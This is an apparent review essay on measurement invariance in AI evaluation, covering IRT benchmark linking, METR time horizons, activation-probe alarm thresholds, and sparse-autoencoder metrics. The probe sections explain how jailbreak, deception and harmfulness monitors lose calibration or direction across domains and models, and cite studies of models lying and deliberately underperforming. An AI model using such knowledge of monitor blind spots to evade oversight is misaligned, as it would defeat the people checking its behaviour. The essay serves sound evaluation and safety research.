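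On questionnaires too, much of the variation comes from features unrelated to the trait. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) found that the symbols labelling the answer options and the wording of the task instructions caused most of the variation in most of the cases tested. Rewording the items usually had one of the smallest effects. Because every item comes with the same symbols and instructions, these could shift all the answers together, which an invariance test would miss.

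### Linking tests that share no questions

Comparisons between domains often rely on incomplete data, because few models are tested on every benchmark. Averaging the available scores favours models that were tested on easy benchmarks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated security products that faced different kinds of attack. Ranking the products by average score gave a correlation of only .81 with the true ranking, while item response theory (IRT) recovered the true ranking perfectly.

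The IRT method works by linking the tests through products, or models, that took more than one of them. Suppose two models take benchmarks X and Y, and a third takes only Y:

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Log odds on X | Log odds on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | not tested | 88% | unknown | 2 |

For both models that took the two tests, Y is one unit harder than X. If the same is true for model 3, its log odds on X should be 3, or a score of 95 per cent, but nothing in the table confirms this. The prediction requires measurement invariance, meaning that each test has the same difficulty and discrimination for models that took both tests as for those that did not. Kang's simulation gave each attack the same difficulty for every product, so it shows the benefit of linking when invariance holds but does not test whether it holds.

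The Epoch Capabilities Index applies linking on a large scale. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible pairs. To ensure enough overlap, they dropped models with three or fewer scores. Their equation treats a whole benchmark like a single IRT item:

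log odds of the predicted score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one slope and one difficulty, which are the same for all models. The researchers fixed WinoGrande's slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the published index's scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Fixing two models' scores determines the scale's zero and unit, but doesn't make the benchmarks behave the same way for later models.

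Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but argue that it is still useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their equation explained 81 per cent of the variance on average. The index was also better than most individual benchmarks at predicting the length of software tasks that models can complete. But much of this success reflects the wide range of models, from early language models to GPT-5. The ten best models in their data lay within about 0.2 units of one another. At a slope of 1, their expected scores would differ by at most five percentage points, so a modest strength in one domain can easily change which of them scores higher there.

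### When new models improve in one domain only

Linking is most vulnerable when progress is uneven. Suppose older models have log odds of 0 on both coding tasks and image tasks. A new generation gains two units in coding and nothing on images. An analyst who wants one capability score has to decide which items kept their difficulty:

| Items assumed stable | Estimated gain in capability | Apparent change in coding difficulty | Apparent change in image difficulty |
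|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Images | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The average of both | 1 | −1 | +1 |

All three rows predict the same scores, so nobody can tell from the data which one is right. If the new models have taken only coding tests, nobody will notice the problem. The first row then applies by default, and the analyst predicts that the new models' score on image tasks has risen from 50 to 88 per cent, when it is still 50.

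Coding and image interpretation may be separate traits, in which case the items need not have changed. A separate score for each trait would then describe the new models correctly, but a single score would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method.

Ho and colleagues' own data contain a milder version of this case. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different skills. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed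 "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. This dimension may matter more than the index to a user choosing between models of similar overall capability.

More recent models may also be improving unevenly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check. METR based this conclusion mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. This evidence does not show how much the model improved on tasks that require judgement, so a linked score based on verifiable tasks should not be used to represent performance on both kinds of task.

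### Keeping old items as anchors

An evaluator who adds benchmarks over time can re-estimate every item after each addition or keep the old estimates fixed. Re-estimating uses all the data but changes the scale, so last year's capability scores are no longer comparable with this year's. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, keep the scale fixed. They choose a small set of anchor questions from each dataset and estimate a new dataset's item parameters while holding those of the existing anchors fixed. Their IRT model also gives each language model several abilities, so it can represent a gain in one domain better than a single index can.

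The method was tested with 395 models on six datasets and with 428 models on 57 MMLU subjects. Using 100 anchor questions per dataset, it predicted full scores to within two or three percentage points. On the six datasets, the predicted ranking of models had a correlation of .94 with the full ranking, compared with .91 when the 100 questions per dataset were chosen at random. The method needed about 100 reference models for reliable results on these six datasets, far more than most evaluators of frontier models have.

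The experiment added datasets in random order, not in order of release, and used models from the same two collections throughout. It therefore shows that one can extend a test without losing accuracy for a given pool of models, but it gives little evidence about whether anchor items keep their parameters for the next generation of models. A stricter test would estimate item parameters using only models released before a certain date, then check in each domain how well those estimates predict the scores of later models.

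Even sound anchors can become uninformative. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes that when a new model's ability lies outside the range of the reference models, too few anchors may be near its level. For example, a model four units above the difficulty of 100 equally discriminating anchors passes about 98 of them, and a model five units above passes about 99, so a full unit of ability changes the score by only about one question.

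The link itself is also uncertain. Its error affects every comparison between the two periods, so testing more models does not average it out. Suppose an old and a new model each have a standard error of 0.1, and the constant that connects their scales has a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of their difference is then √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.24. Ignoring the link's error would give 0.14. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) accounts for error in estimating the link by repeating the linking for many plausible sets of item estimates, but a gain confined to one domain can still bias the link.

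### Human working time as a common scale

METR links tasks in another way, through the time that people need for them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. The prediction comes from a logistic curve:

log odds of success = slope × log2(time horizon / task length)

Each time a task's length doubles, the log odds of success fall by a fixed amount, the slope of the curve. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied this curve to nine benchmarks. Time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Time horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter, but grew at a similar rate.

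For several benchmarks, METR had only overall scores, from which one cannot estimate both the slope and the time horizon. It therefore assumed the average slope from its software tasks, about 0.6. The assumption matters. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people eight minutes and a model passes 80 per cent:

| Assumed slope | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 197 minutes |
| 0.6 | 40 minutes |
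| 1.2 | 18 minutes |

In effect, METR assumed equal loadings across domains. This assumption sometimes failed where METR could check it. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6, so assuming 0.6 greatly exaggerated the time horizon of o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The slope also differed between model generations. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, longer questions seemed much harder than short ones for GPT-4 Turbo, but barely harder for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A wrong slope could explain part of the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use, but probably not all of it.

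Comparing time horizons between domains also assumes that a minute of human work represents the same difficulty for AI in each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer test of computer use, casts doubt on this assumption. Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76 per cent were also hard for agents, but so were 44 per cent of the tasks that are easy for people. The paper attributes this to the demands of perceiving and operating the screen, which can make a model fail even a short task.

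Human time converts unevenly to difficulty within software too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Increasing a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Two domains with the same doubling time may be progressing at different rates if one domain's models are in the flat region and the other's are beyond it.

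When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite, and that time horizons for all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude. In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time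 horizon of many hours on software tasks would not have predicted either result.

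## Activation probes and alarm thresholds across models and domains

Benchmarks and time horizons compare whole models, but people usually use activation probes to judge whether a single prompt or reply is a problem. They choose an operating threshold and raise an alarm when the probe's score exceeds it. In a new domain or model, the probe may stop ranking harmful cases above harmless ones. Or it may rank them as well as before, but with all the scores shifted relative to the threshold.

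### How a score becomes an alarm

Each layer of a language model produces an activation, a list of typically several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score. For an activation of (2, −1, 3) and weights of (0.5, 1, 0.4), the score is 1 − 1 + 1.2 = 1.2, which is above a threshold of 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

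A simple way to find the probe's weights is to subtract the average activations for harmless cases from the average for known violations. The developer then sets the threshold at the score that only, say, 5 per cent of a set of harmless cases exceed.

In the terms of the factor model,

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

Let the trait be 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless case. Suppose the intercept is 0, the loading is 2, the threshold is 1.645 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A harmless case raises an alarm when its noise exceeds 1.645, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The loading adds 2 to a violation's score, so a violation raises an alarm when its noise exceeds −0.355, and the probe detects 64 per cent of violations.

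Researchers usually report the AUROC instead, the chance that a randomly chosen violation outscores a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between two such scores is

(intercept + loading + noise of violation) − (intercept + noise of harmless case)

The intercept cancels in the difference between a positive example's score and a negative example's score. That difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or .92, whatever the intercept. The false-alarm rate does change with the intercept, because the threshold stays fixed when the scores shift.

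| Change in the new domain | AUROC | False alarms | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .92 | 5.0% | 64% |
| Intercept rises by 0.5 | .92 | 12.6% | 80% |
| Intercept falls by 0.5 | .92 | 1.6% | 44% |
| Loading and noise both 1.5 times as large | .92 | 13.6% | 82% |
| Loading falls to 1 | .76 | 5.0% | 26% |

When only the intercept changes, the probe keeps its direction and its metric invariance but loses scalar invariance. A constant AUROC does not guarantee even equal loadings, because stretching all the scores leaves their order unchanged (row four). In rows two to four, resetting the threshold on harmless cases from the new domain restores both the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 64 per cent detection rate. Resetting it cannot restore both rates in the last row, where the probe is much worse at separating the two kinds of case.

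Pooling the domains barely reveals the problem. If half the cases come from the original domain and half from one whose intercept is 0.5 higher, the overall AUROC falls only from .921 to .915.

### A threshold carried across twenty compliance domains

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests both parts of a probe separately across 20 domains of written rules, including data protection, healthcare privacy, financial regulation and the content policies of online platforms. In each domain, the researchers computed the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating cases in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. They used separate cases to choose the layer, set the threshold and test the probe. Then they applied each domain's probe and threshold to the other 19 domains, which gives 380 ordered pairs.

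| Measure | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | .952 | .943 on average, at least .79 in every pair |
| False alarms, threshold set for 5% | 5.0% | Median 7%; 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| False alarms, threshold set to detect 95% of violations | 27.7% | 34.7% on average; 77–94% at the 95th percentile |

The probe's direction transfers almost without loss. Its alarm threshold is acceptable for a typical pair of domains, but in the worst 5% of pairs it produces at least five times as many false alarms as intended.

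Sampling error explains only part of this spread. Most domains have about 100 compliant cases for setting the threshold and another 100 for testing it. If scores were distributed identically in every domain, sampling error alone would put the 95th percentile at about 11 per cent.

If the noise is normal and only the intercept changes, as in the simple model above, a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent corresponds to a shift of 0.17 standard deviations of noise. Rates of 26 to 31 per cent correspond to shifts of 1.0 to 1.15 standard deviations, about half the distance between the average violation and the average compliant case. These conversions are rough because Sadhu and colleagues found that compliant and violating scores have unequal variances, and because a stretched scale could produce the same false-alarm rates as a shifted one.

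A threshold can also be far too strict. The same audit covers guard models, which are separate language models trained to flag harmful text. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked the compliance cases well, with an AUROC of .908. But at its standard threshold, it detected only 8 per cent of violations and almost never raised a false alarm. At a new threshold that allowed a 10 per cent false alarm rate, it detected 70 per cent.

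### Where the direction fails too

All 20 domains come from one dataset with a common format, which makes transfer easier. Sadhu and colleagues also pooled four sets of compliance cases and tested the resulting direction on seven safety datasets. The average AUROC was .55 from compliance to safety and .48 from safety to compliance. On questions about professional conduct in finance and law, the safety direction had AUROCs of .29 and .31, so it tended to rank violations below compliant cases. In the measurement model, this is a negative loading, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

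Probes for deception have a similar weakness. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B using three datasets the probes were not trained on. The directions with the largest weights seemed to encode surface features of the training examples. The researchers asked a language model to judge which of the main directions of variation looked like deception in general, then trained probes on those alone. This closed 78 per cent of the gap to a probe trained on the test data for a dataset about insider trading, and 25 per cent for one about deliberate underperformance.

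Even a direction that transfers well may not measure the intended trait. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every compliance case and refitted the probe, its AUROC was .955, compared with .952 with the rule included. A direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews reached .914 on the same task. The probe may therefore respond to descriptions that sound like wrongdoing, regardless of what the rule allows.

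To check this, the researchers built 200 sets of cases in which neither the rule nor the situation alone predicts the answer. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Applying them to a retail account holding $2,500 breaks the rule, but applying them to an institutional account with the same balance does not. A second rule swaps the two limits, which reverses both verdicts. The original probe scored at chance (.501). A language model that had to answer with a single word did about the same (.507), but it reached .849 on a sample of the cases when it could reason step by step. The high AUROC across the 20 domains thus shows that the probe ranks cases consistently, but is little evidence that it measures compliance with a given rule.

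### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Developers often set thresholds on curated prompts because these are easy to obtain and known to be harmless. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds on prompts from real users, using detectors for jailbreak prompts on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give 5 per cent false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. The table gives the results for a linear probe, with detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreak.

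| Model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 77% | 40% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9 per cent. More prompts from Dolly would not have solved the problem. Another detector, MTK, had fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on an equally small sample from ToxicChat.

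The probe's training may be part of the cause. Its 800 harmless training examples included 300 from Dolly, so the probe had learned to give such prompts low scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a simple filter that measures how unusual the text looks, and has no such training, also exceeded its 5 per cent budget on all four models.

More false alarms do not necessarily mean that invariance has failed. The label "harmless" covers a range, and real users' harmless prompts may be closer to harmful ones than curated instructions are. If so, the higher scores reflect impact, a real difference in the trait between the two groups. Either way, the operator has to deal with the same number of alarms.

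Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false alarm rate on that source back to between 3 and 5 per cent, but detection fell on every model. The earlier detection rates had depended on a threshold that was too low for real traffic. Suppose a service built on Llama-2 receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are jailbreaks spread evenly over the twelve families. With the Dolly threshold, the probe detects about 95 of them and raises about 19,800 false alarms. With the ToxicChat threshold, it detects about 70 and raises 4,000. A reviewer would find one jailbreak in every 209 alarms with the Dolly threshold and one in every 58 with the ToxicChat threshold.

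A monitor with a high AUROC can also detect very few attacks. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of .942 but detected only 11 per cent of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4 per cent, and all of them at 7.6 per cent. Nearly all these prompts scored higher than about 94 per cent of harmless prompts, which is enough for a high AUROC, but few scored higher than 95 per cent of them. A small error in setting the threshold can therefore make the monitor miss most of this family.

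### What "the same probe" means in another model

A probe's weights are meaningful only for the language model it was trained on, because different models' activation spaces have no shared axes. Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. Model A represents violations as (1, 0) and harmless cases as (0, 1), and model B does the reverse. A probe with weights (1, 0) scores every violation above every harmless case in A and below every harmless case in B, although both models contain the same information.

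Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations of the same length and the same number of layers, so a probe from either model can run directly on the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests this on several trivia tasks. The average AUROC fell from .97 within a model to .48 across models, which is about chance.

Researchers who apply "the same probe" to several models must therefore mean something other than the same weights on the same numbers.

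| Meaning of "the same probe" | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same training recipe | Labelled examples, method of choosing a layer, fitting method | Weights, and the unit and zero of the score |
| A learned map between activation spaces | The original weights and, if desired, the threshold | How accurately the map carries over the trait |
| Similarity to shared reference texts | The reference texts and a weight for each | How the texts relate to the trait in each model |

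The same method for fitting a probe can work well in many models. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their compliance probe on twelve models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the average AUROC was between .948 and .964. But each refit creates its own scale, so a score of 2 in one model need not mean the same level of risk as a score of 2 in another, and the similar AUROCs cannot show whether it does. The test of carried-over thresholds used only the 1-billion-parameter model.

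A learned map between two models is meant to preserve the scale of a probe's scores. The researcher runs the same texts through both models and finds the transformation, often a rotation, that best aligns their activations. For a probe of whether answers are faithful to their context, *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) reports that a rotation between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B raised the correlation between the transferred scores and the target model's own scores from .10 to .31. This correlation is still weak, and lower than for models with a common ancestor. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a probe for malicious instructions in an agent's memory regained much of its accuracy in other architectures after a rotation. Matching the models' main directions of variation did not work, presumably because the directions in which activations vary most may not be the ones that encode the trait.

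Mapping between two models is easier when the second is an updated version of the first. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmfulness, privacy, high-stakes situations and refusal on two open models, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Quantising a model rarely reduced the probes' performance much. After fine-tuning, between 43 and 54 per cent of the probes lost at least .05 of AUROC, depending on the method. Newly trained probes recovered nearly all of the loss, which shows that the information was usually still in the activations.

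Duan then learned a map from the updated activations back to the original ones, without labels. The map was enough in all 111 cases that needed repair, and none required recalibrating the scores. But a case counted as repaired if the map recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised it above .70. Ordinary recalibration shifts or stretches the scores without reordering them, so it cannot change the AUROC, and this test could not have shown that recalibration was necessary.

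### Probes built on shared reference texts

The third approach describes each activation by its relations to other activations in the same model, so it doesn't need a map. In the two-number example, a new violation lies close to a known violation and at a right angle to a known harmless case in both models. If every model processes the same reference texts, a probe can use the similarities to those texts instead of the raw numbers. The reference texts serve much the same purpose as anchor items in a test for differential item functioning (DIF), and using them requires a similar assumption, that they relate to the trait in the same way in each model.

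The choice of references can greatly affect detection. MTK also compares prompts with reference examples, though within a single model. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 1,600 references with prompts resembling one family of jailbreaks and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79 to 73 per cent. On Mistral, the same change lowered average detection of the other families from 47 to about 10 per cent.

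In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used shared references to detect deception in three small models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, both honestly and falsely in a role-playing game. The probe used the similarity of each activation to 48 neutral prompts. When trained on one model and tested on another, it had an AUROC between .87 and .98 in all six pairings, with a mean of .933.

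The prompts for lies were longer, however, because they had to explain the game, so the probe might have detected their length. Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, with AUROCs of .87 to .90, but transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 dropped sharply or reversed. The AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from .96 to nearly 0, which means the probe still separated the two kinds of answer but scored almost every honest one above the lies.

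The filler itself may be the cause, since it changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, and the experiment cannot separate this from an effect of length. The results are still good evidence of transfer between two small models instructed to lie about a few simple facts, but weak evidence for a signature of deception that all model families share.

Nyoma also standardised the similarities within each model, giving them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes a shift that affects all of a model's cases, but it makes the scale depend on the proportion that are lies. Suppose a developer takes the probe from the start of this section, standardises its scores on a sample in which half the cases are violations, and sets the threshold for 5 per cent false alarms. If an operator then standardises the scores again on traffic with 1 per cent violations and keeps the threshold, the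 false-alarm rate rises to 31 per cent, even though the probe and the model are unchanged.

Bakker and Louizos tested the method independently, though not on deception. They kept the original model's mean and standard deviation when they moved a probe, which avoids this problem. For Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where raw weights had failed, shared references raised the average AUROC on trivia to .94. Much of this success came from tasks where the probe predicted the correct option. That option is the same whichever model reads the question, so these tasks provide less evidence about the models' own behaviour.

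Their safety task is more relevant to monitoring. Six models replied to the same prompts, a guard model labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and the probe had to predict the label from the activations.

| Source of prompts | Probe | AUROC | Unsafe replies detected at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Trained on the same model | .949 | 82% |
| BeaverTails | Transferred from another model | .811 | 55% |
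| Toxic-chat | Trained on the same model | .875 | 66% |
| Toxic-chat | Transferred from another model | .816 | 48% |

On Toxic-chat, the AUROC fell by only .06, but the share of unsafe replies that the probe missed rose from a third to about half. Picking the source model whose probe transferred best to the other known models raised detection to 64 per cent on BeaverTails and 53 per cent on Toxic-chat.

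These detection rates assume that the threshold is set correctly for each new model. Bakker and Louizos measured them at the threshold that gave exactly 10 per cent false alarms in the target model, so they did not test whether a threshold could be transferred along with the probe. Finding that threshold requires replies from the target model that are known to be safe, but the method was meant to avoid the need for labels from that model. Where unsafe replies are very rare, an operator could approximate the threshold using unlabelled traffic.

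Transfer to models outside the original six was uneven. On Toxic-chat prompts, the AUROC was .88 for OLMo-3-7B, .73 for Gemma-3-12B and .67 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached only .73, so transfer explains only part of the low score for that model. In a separate task, probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. For GPT-OSS, a transferred probe scored .52 and one trained on the model itself scored .79, so the model's activations contained predictive information that the transferred probe did not capture.

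Probes can also transfer in only one direction. On exam questions, a probe from the 1-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of .95 on the 70-billion-parameter version, almost as high as the larger model's own probe. In the opposite direction, the AUROC was .51. Across the trivia tasks, probes transferred best to models that answered the questions accurately. Measuring that accuracy requires labelled answers, so a team without them cannot use it to predict whether a probe will transfer.

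## Sparse-autoencoder and reasoning-faithfulness scores across models

A probe detects one property that its developer chose in advance. Interpretability researchers also want to know what else a model represents, and whether its written reasoning shows how it reached an answer. They have scores for both, but the scores can differ between models for reasons largely unrelated to how understandable the models are.

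### What a sparse autoencoder's scores measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. Its encoder turns each of a language model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few features that are active. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic form as

feature strengths = ReLU(encoder weights × activation + encoder bias)

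rebuilt activation = decoder weights × feature strengths + decoder bias

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one concept, such as legal language.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers score sparse autoencoders indirectly. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Sparsity is usually the average number of active features. In automated interpretability, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common, and another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. It can make this prediction for whole passages (detection) or marked words (fuzzing).

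High scores on sparsity and reconstruction don't guarantee that anyone can understand the features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature and still offer no insight.

### Scores that change while the model stays the same

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Wider SAEs generally had higher interpretability scores and preserved more of the model's ability to predict text. But most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate as width increased. For example, instead of a feature for mammals, an SAE may learn one for pigs and another for all mammals except pigs. Because scores changed with width even on a single model, an evaluator who compared a wide SAE on one model with a narrow SAE on another could mistake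 a difference in width for a difference between the models.

The scale of the activations has a larger effect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few unusually large values can put most of the variance along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share = w × unexplained share along the direction + (1 − w) × unexplained share elsewhere

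SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. If the trait is the reconstruction error in the other directions, its loading is 1 − w, which differs greatly between models. The last column below shows the score each model's SAE would get if it left 20 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained.

| Model | w | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | .999 | 99.98% |
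| GPT-2 | .970 | 99.4% |
| Pythia-160M | .934 | 98.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | .781 | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | .700 | 94.0% |

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of that outside the dominant direction. To get the same score, an SAE for Gemma-2-9B could miss only about 0.13 per cent of the variance outside that model's dominant direction.

The loading also depends on the layer and on which tokens the evaluator includes. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction has a much smaller share of the variance at the final layer than in the middle. Leaving out the first token of each text lowers this share, w, from .97 to .03 in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at .997. If an autoencoder left 20 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, leaving out the first token would lower Llama's score from 99.4 to 80.6 per cent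 and hardly change Qwen's. Unlike most failures of metric invariance, this one can be corrected exactly, by reporting the error outside the dominant direction.

Feature strengths have no natural unit either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that doubling a feature's decoder weights and halving its strength leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a scale, as they do with the factor model. Unless they choose it the same way for two SAEs, a strength of 1 may not mean the same thing in both.

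Automated interpretability scores also depend on choices in the evaluation procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows how much of the variance in detection scores, the most stable of their four metrics, came from lasting differences between features.

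| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | .82 | .93 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | .75 | .85 |
| Source of the texts | .15 | .41 |
| Random sample of texts from one source | .18 | .07 |

Low values in the third row may be partly legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on encyclopedia text. That explanation doesn't apply to the last row. Averages were steadier. Mean detection scores in Pythia-160M stayed between .655 and .688 across four sources of text. A study that averages over many features is therefore safer than one that picks the ten best. But SAE design explained at most 11 per cent of the variance on any metric, so researchers who used different procedures can't attribute a gap between their scores to the design of their SAEs.

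Features can also fail to carry over between domains. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a refusal feature found with chat-formatted text did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same language model. If the same features do not reflect the same traits in both domains, even configural invariance fails.

### Trained and untrained models as known groups

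A known-groups check scores groups known to differ in a trait, and a measure that gives them the same score is faulty. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and with versions from before training. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on each and scored 100 features per SAE.

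In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores for interpretability and reconstruction. But interpretability scores fell almost to chance in a more extreme case, when a trained model received random noise in place of each word's usual representation.

The scores may be similar because random networks preserve structure in the text. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing. The scores may be correct if the construct is how easily people can describe a feature. But if it is how well an SAE reveals what the model has learned, trained and random networks get nearly the same score despite differing enormously in the trait. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the groups. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while in random models they remained tied to one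 or a few.

Interpretability scores distinguished trained from random networks more clearly in the smallest models than in the largest. Scores also rose with size among the random models, even though none of them had learned anything. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the larger models had larger SAEs with more specific features. Whatever the cause, a higher score for a larger model is not enough to show that its features are more meaningful.

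Later studies mostly support these doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the SAE random instead of the language model. Their restricted SAEs scored .87 for interpretability, compared with .90 for fully trained ones. The version that came closest had to keep its feature directions near their random starting points, but the directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for real learning. The paper's results on artificial data are harder to dismiss because the true features were known. In the more realistic of two settings, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

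Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, similarly checked the SAEBench metrics by following SAEs through training. Two metrics of how well an SAE separates concepts got worse during training, at least at some settings, so a barely trained SAE could score higher than a fully trained one. Automated interpretability scores were fairly repeatable. On one standard SAE, a difference of .016 between two single runs would be significant at the 5 per cent level. By that standard, Korznikov and colleagues' gap of .03 may be real, though it is small for a comparison between learned and largely random features.

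One proposed remedy is to retrain the SAE from a different random start and check whether the same features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 had high detection scores but did not recur. However, activation scale distorts this measure too. In the trained GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE, because many different sets of features can reconstruct the dominant direction. When they removed that direction before training the SAEs, between 73 and 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

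Random models can also serve as a baseline for each family. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) scores features found directly in the activations, without an SAE, and this score does separate trained from random models.

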